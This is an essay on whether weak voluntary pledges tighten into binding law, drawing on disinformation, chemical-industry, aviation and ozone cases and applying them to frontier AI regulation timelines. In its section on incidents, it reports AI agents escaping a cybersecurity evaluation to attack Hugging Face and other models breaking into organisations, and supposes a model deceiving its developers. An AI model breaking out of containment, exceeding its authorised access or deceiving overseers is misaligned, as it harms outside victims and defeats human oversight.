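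Some of the cuts are less serious than they look. TikTok and Google's advertising service account for 48 of the 58 lost measures on political advertising, and both said the measures didn't apply because they no longer accept political adverts. Without those 48, the overall cut would still be about 27%. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network also found in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some of the platforms had for years ignored the commitments they have now dropped, so the cut brought their commitments into line with what they were already doing.

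The platforms knew when auditing would start and promised less shortly beforehand, which is stronger evidence of the ratchet effect than the rewording of AI companies' safety frameworks. It also resembles the variation on Haack and Schoeneborn's model in which companies that have only been pretending to keep their commitments abandon them once outsiders can see what they do. But the effect of the legal change is hard to separate from other causes. American politics had turned against content moderation, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Meta cut its promises for Facebook and Instagram by only about 15%, though, so its change of policy can't explain most of the reduction.

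The law behind the code limits the damage when platforms leave it. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* notes that platforms dropping a measure must find another way to meet their legal duties. X left the code but is still subject to the Act, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included withholding data from researchers. A company that leaves an American AI pledge faces no comparable federal law.

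### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry sank, and people living more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between careful and careless companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program it made a condition of membership. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. Each company assessed its own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled anyone for falling short.

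King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using factories' compulsory reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from a factory of its size in the same industry. The sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies.

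The members tended to be dirtier than other companies to begin with, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Membership could also protect a company after an accident, because the company could say it had followed accepted practice.

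The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox also compared each company before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this was a weak test.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to account for companies choosing whether to join by using facts about a company's other factories to predict its membership. For instance, if local regulators push Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, but that push doesn't make its Louisiana plant any cleaner. Any extra improvement in Louisiana is then easier to attribute to the programme. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, the study found no reduction in pollution from membership. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic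 air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would otherwise have been, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

By 2002 the association had accepted that self-assessment wasn't enough. Its vice president told Duke University's student newspaper that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a security programme would have outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Certification by an independent auditor became mandatory in 2005, more than 15 years after the overall programme began.

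Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with other plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

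Under the bait-and-switch theory, performance should have improved, because companies had signed up under light inspection and then had to let auditors in. One possible reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors certified a company's management system, and a company with an orderly system can still pollute heavily. Emissions had also been public since the late 1980s, so the auditors had little to expose about them. Either way, the result is a warning about the 2026 White House accord, whose outside auditors would also check internal controls.

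King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which a study by Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer companies to watch, those companies competed less, and a government regulator backed it. Twice it shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. Responsible Care later brought in outsiders, but it still had no government regulator to back it.

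The programme's influence on the law was mixed. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the programme has much in common with the accident-prevention plans that Congress required in the Clean Air Act. But Congress was debating that law at about the time the industry was writing its codes, so Congress didn't simply copy them.

There is a stronger case that the security code the association added after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 led to binding rules. According to von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, it paved the way for federal rules on protecting chemical plants, which came about six years later, in 2007. Both the code and the rules sorted plants into tiers by risk and relied on assessments of each site's vulnerability. But Congress had given the rules an expiry date and let them lapse in July 2023, so codification secured the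 requirements for 16 years.

### Aviation

Wildeford gives no source for his claim that aviation rules grew out of airlines' voluntary standards, and in the early history of American aviation, federal rules mostly came first. A private club had issued pilots' licences that federal law did not require, but Congress introduced compulsory pilots' licences and aircraft inspections in the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The airlines' main trade association dates only from 1936. Aviation companies had asked for the 1926 law because they thought the public wouldn't fly until the government made flying safer.

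His account fits some later practices better. In 1978 a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was preoccupied with the landing gear, and ten people died. In 1981 United began training crews to share information and challenge a captain's mistakes. Other airlines copied the training, and the Federal Aviation Administration made it compulsory for airline pilots from 1998. This voluntary practice became law, but it took 17 years, and a regulator with power over every airline already existed.

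### Conditions for tightening

The table gives the time from each weak start to the first stricter step, and the conditions that seem to have helped.

| Case | Weak start | Stricter step | Years between | Conditions that helped | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 | Visible damage, substitutes, trade restrictions | CFC ban in developed countries by 1996; ozone layer recovering |
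| Climate | UN convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997; in force 2005 | 5.5 to agree, 13 to take effect | Growing scientific agreement | Countries set their own targets again from 2015 |
| Disinformation | EU code, 2018 | Legal recognition, 2025 | 7 | A law with fines behind the code | Platforms cut their promises by 31% |
| Chemical pollution | Responsible Care, 1989 | Compulsory certification by the industry's own rule, 2005 | 15–16 | Public distrust, critical research | No measurable effect on emissions or accidents |
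| Chemical security | Industry security code, 2001 | Federal rules, 2007 | 6 | Terrorist attacks, a ready-made model | Rules lapsed in 2023 |
| Airline crew training | United's programme, 1981 | Federal requirement, 1998 | 17 | Fatal crash, existing regulator | Still required |

Of the six cases, only ozone combines rules that tightened quickly with strong evidence that the problem is getting better. It is also the case people cite most, which makes it a poor guide to how often weak commitments succeed. Suppose 10 out of 100 weak commitments become strict rules, and historians write about nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that fade away. Their readers would conclude that weak commitments succeed half the time, when the true rate is one in ten. Nobody has counted the forgotten pledges, so the real rate is unknown. Six cases are also too few to show which conditions were necessary.

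Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that helped countries protect the ozone layer. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they are easier to supervise than the users of fossil fuels. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also gave legislators a visible harm to respond to. But outsiders have nothing like the daily measurements of the ozone layer, so they depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Some developers may also gain from rules that bind their rivals, as American CFC producers did.

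A company that keeps the most demanding AI promise, to hold back a frontier model, has only its older models to sell instead, whereas DuPont could stop selling CFCs and offer the same customers another chemical.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice is at a disadvantage in Europe, where the AI Act applies to it anyway. In the United States, Microsoft and Amazon could leave the 2026 accord unsigned without any obvious loss. None of the three AI pledges has a voting rule like the ozone treaty's. A future pledge could let two-thirds of its signatories raise the minimum for all of them, though a company that disliked the result could still leave. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts how far an industry can punish its own members, so a government would probably have to run the vote and enforce the outcome.

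## Whether tightening can come in time

Governments have moved about as fast on AI as they did on ozone, where the first binding cuts came two and a half years after a vague convention. But refrigerators used much the same gas in 1987 as in 1985, whereas AI models change a great deal in two years. An AI law passed as quickly as the ozone cuts may therefore still come after the models it was meant to govern.

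### From promise to penalty

The table shows the number of months from each pledge to the first date a government could punish a company for failing to do something similar.

| Pledge | Enforceable counterpart | Months |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Biden's executive order on test results, October 2023 to January 2025 | 3 |
| White House, July 2023 | California's SB 53, which covers some of the same ground, January 2026 | 29 |
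| Seoul, May 2024 | SB 53: publish a framework and follow it, January 2026 | 19 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | EU fines, which also back the promise to stop for companies that sign the Code of Practice, August 2026 | 26 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | 31 |
| White House, September 2026 | None by the start of December 2026 | – |

The three-month lag was for the one measure that didn't last. The 26-month figure understates how long the EU took, because its negotiators had agreed on the AI Act five months before the Seoul summit. The power to fine came about 32 months after that agreement, and the first company to pay a fine may do so much later.

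If the 2026 accord follows the Seoul pattern, its first enforceable counterpart will arrive in spring 2028 and a European-style one late that year.

### What models gain in 26 months

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much models improve in such a period. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

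METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent measurements put the doubling time at about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the horizon doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

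2^(m/d).

Over the 26 months from Seoul to the first possible European fine, horizons would grow about 90-fold if they doubled every four months and 13-fold if they doubled every seven. A ten-minute horizon would grow to about 15 hours at the faster rate and a little over two hours at the slower one. Even over California's 19 months, horizons would grow about 27-fold or 7-fold.

Those multiples are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but even a 10% error in a four-month doubling time, once compounded, turns 90-fold into between 60-fold and about 150-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either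 direction.

Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For a model that started at ten minutes, the first part of its 90-fold rise would have been easy.

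In May 2026, when METR published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Having people attempt long tasks is expensive, and in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The ten-minute model in the example stops just short of the 16-hour limit, but extending the same curve over the next 26 months would take it into the range METR considers unreliable.

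METR has since tried to extend its measurements. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

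Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research was around three hours at best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like this to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

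Naam is convincing about the level, but a cautious reader might be slower to accept the claim about growth, and OpenAI's figures give some grounds for that caution. In March its agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at low success rates had more than doubled in seven months. If that pace continued for 26 months, the length would still rise more than 13-fold.

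Tightening commitments in time is difficult whichever curve is right. Wildeford observed in early 2025 that AI regularly goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years, about as long as it took to turn the Seoul promises into law.

### How much time the forecasters allow

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,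 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again. It also admitted that the original method has a large weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

In November the group forecast a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

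The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds steady, Anthropic would make as much progress during a 26-month legislative delay starting now as it would have made in 52 months at the earlier rate.

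Outsiders can't check much of this. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A sceptic it quotes complained that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needed better evidence.

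The forecasts also depend on the method. In the November update, simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Before that adjustment, even the model's most aggressive version gave such a speed-up a chance of under 4%, so the model is a weak guide to the next year. Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a superhuman researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away.

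Anyone persuaded by Naam would expect later dates. Suppose a forecaster expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms nearly every professional in every desk job, only in 2050. Treating 2050 as the deadline for a law would still be a mistake, because a model could be very good at breaking into computers, or at helping someone make a pathogen, long before it could outperform most lawyers and architects. Conversely, an automated coder is not dangerous on the day it arrives. These forecasts are about milestones, but the law has to be in place before a particular kind of harm becomes likely, and there is no agreed date for that. A planner therefore has to consider deadlines of one, three and fifteen years.

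### A pledge now or a law later

A simple model shows how much the choice of deadline matters. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates it uses. Suppose a binding law arrives at random at a steady yearly rate h, and the deadline is T years away. The chance that it arrives in time is

1 − e^(−hT).

Suppose the rate is 0.25 a year without a pledge, so the average wait for the law is four years. If signing a pledge delays the law, the rate falls to 0.15 and the average wait rises to nearly seven years. If the pledge gives legislators a starting point, the rate rises to 0.35 and the average wait falls to just under three years.

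| Deadline | Pledge forestalls the law (0.15) | No pledge (0.25) | Pledge is a foothold (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | 22% | 30% |
| 3 years | 36% | 53% | 65% |
| 15 years | 89% | 98% | 99% |

A pledge that forestalls legislation does the most damage when the deadline is about five years away, where it lowers the chance of a timely law by about 19 percentage points. The effect is smaller at fifteen years, because the law will probably arrive in time with or without a pledge, and at one year, because it probably won't arrive in time even in the best case.

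These figures assume that a law takes effect as soon as it passes. New York's takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. If every law took that long, a one-year deadline would leave no time to pass one. A three-year deadline would leave two years, and the middle row would fall to 26%, 39% and 50%.

So far the pledge does nothing except change the odds of a law, which is unfair to it, because companies may behave better in the meantime. Let b be the value of one year of the pledge, as a share of the value of having the law in time. Companies also loosen their pledges, so suppose that the pledge loses its force at a yearly rate λ. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about 29 months, which would suggest a λ of around 0.4, though one promise is a slim basis for a number. The expected time for which the pledge does any good, before it lapses or a law replaces it or the deadline passes,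 is

(1 − e^(−(λ + h)T)) / (λ + h)

years. Accepting the pledge is worth b times this, plus the chance of a timely law at the new rate. Holding out is worth the chance at the old rate.

If the pledge makes a later law more likely, accepting it is better, because it also does some good in the meantime. If the pledge makes the law less likely, holding out is better whenever b, the value of a year of the pledge relative to the law, is too small. In that case, with a three-year deadline, the pledge lowers the chance of a timely law by 16.5 percentage points and, allowing for loosening, does some good for 1.47 years. Each of those years must therefore be worth at least 11.2% as much as the law to make up for the loss.

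| Deadline | Chance of a timely law lost by forestalling | Holding out wins if b is below (no loosening) | Holding out wins if b is below (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 points | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| 3 years | 17 points | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| 15 years | 8 points | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Loosening raises the threshold in every row, and raises it most for the long deadline, because a pledge that stayed firm would have years to be useful. A pledge that got auditors into every signatory, with real access and a duty to publish, might well provide a tenth of a law's value each year. The 2026 accord sets no date for hiring an auditor, and it would be unlikely to provide that much until companies start doing what it describes.

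In practice, whoever has to decide doesn't know whether the pledge is a foothold or will forestall the law. If the interim benefit, b, is zero and the deadline is three years away, accepting makes sense only if they are at least 57% sure that the pledge is a foothold. With fifteen years the threshold rises to 82%, because the law is very likely to come anyway and the pledge can add little. If b is 5% and λ is 0.4, the three-year threshold falls to about a third, and with fifteen years accepting is better even if the pledge is certain to forestall the law. Disagreements about weak pledges that seem political may therefore be about b, which is how much companies do because they have signed.

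The model assumes that all laws are equally valuable and permanent, but Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. It also assumes that laws pass at a steady rate, while legislation tends to come in bursts.

### Whether incidents shorten the wait

People who expect a faster response usually have those bursts in mind. A frightening incident can make possible a law that had no chance the month before. If an incident raises the rate in the model from 0.25 to 1 for six months, the chance of a law within three years rises from 53% to 68%, slightly higher than with a permanent foothold.

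The 2026 break-ins are the closest thing to a test. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

OpenAI says it reacted within weeks. It reports that the time its researchers logged on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that this growth sped up significantly after it responded to the attack. The administration's most prominent response was the White House accord, which came 11 weeks after the break-in and includes a line about models that hack. The accord is also a pledge, and earlier pledges hadn't prevented the break-in.

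Congress has been slower. Crowell & Moring expect the breaches to push the new Congress towards cybersecurity. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards agency write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which is close to what the agents had just done. Neither bill had become law by the start of December.

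That was less than five months after the attack, so it is too early to conclude that the incident won't lead to tightening. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the ozone hole was reported. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House might shorten the wait after the next incident. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, working out what went wrong and advising Congress.

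Waiting for incidents is still a poor plan. An incident has to be bad enough to change votes but mild enough to leave time for legislation, and nobody can control how bad it will be. It also has to become public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If a model deceived its developers inside a laboratory, there would be no outside victim to disclose it. Laws written after an incident also tend to address that kind of incident. Several current proposals concern hacking by agents and would help little if the next failure involved a pathogen.

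### Whether ready text speeds things up

Supporters also argue that pledges give legislators something to copy. This is true, and it has saved some time. SB 53's framework provisions took effect about six months after Wiener added them to the bill.

But drafting was a small part of the delay in either state, so better source material wouldn't have shortened it by much. SB 1047 gave California usable text almost two years before the state had a law in force, and the governor's veto accounts for much of that gap. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, but it won't apply to companies until January 2027.

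Congress, too, already has drafts to work from. The full text of the FRONTIER Act has existed since the summer, and Anthropic has supplied another draft. Wiener has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. But Congress lacks agreement on who should handle the subject and enough votes to pass anything. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Having a dozen competing drafts may even slow Congress down.

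Having legal text ready should help more in the states. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. A state that wanted a frontier law in 2027 could copy California's almost word for word. That would raise h for the duties already in California's law, but not for the promise to stop, because no American state has written that promise into law.

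Existing laws can work quickly against harms that resemble old ones, because they don't need to be drafted. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on prerecorded calls. But such laws punish people after the harm is done, which is too late for the worst outcomes.

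### Whether slowing down buys time

If a law can't be passed sooner, it may be possible to delay the deadline by slowing AI development. In the model, the chance of a timely law depends only on h multiplied by T, so halving the speed of AI development has the same effect as doubling the yearly rate at which laws arrive. With no pledge and a three-year deadline, either change would raise the chance from 53% to 78%, which is more than any plausible improvement in the wording of a pledge would achieve.

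Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The second sets out a five-part plan for legislation, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*. OpenAI has suggested tracking the pace using the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It also says that AI companies should have to report publicly how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would let others see whether a slowdown was real.

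But a voluntary slowdown is itself an expensive pledge with no penalty for breaking it, and Anthropic has already abandoned a similar promise to pause. The newsletter that reported on Amodei's second essay also reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, a new flagship model from OpenAI.

One careful company can't delay the deadline much by itself, because the deadline depends on which developer reaches a dangerous capability first. Suppose three developers would get there in 3, 3.5 and 4 years. If only the leader halves its speed, the deadline moves from 3 years to 3.5, and the chance of a timely law rises from 53% to 58%. If all three halve their speed, the deadline moves to 6 years and the chance rises to 78%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the two slower developers, who have the most to gain by not slowing down.

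A slowdown could also reduce the pressure on legislators, who might see it as proof that the industry can regulate itself. If it halved h as well as the speed of development, the two effects would cancel and the law would be no more likely to arrive in time. Campaigners who win a voluntary slowdown would therefore need to attach it to a bill straight away, preferably one that makes the slowdown compulsory for every developer while the companies still say they want it.
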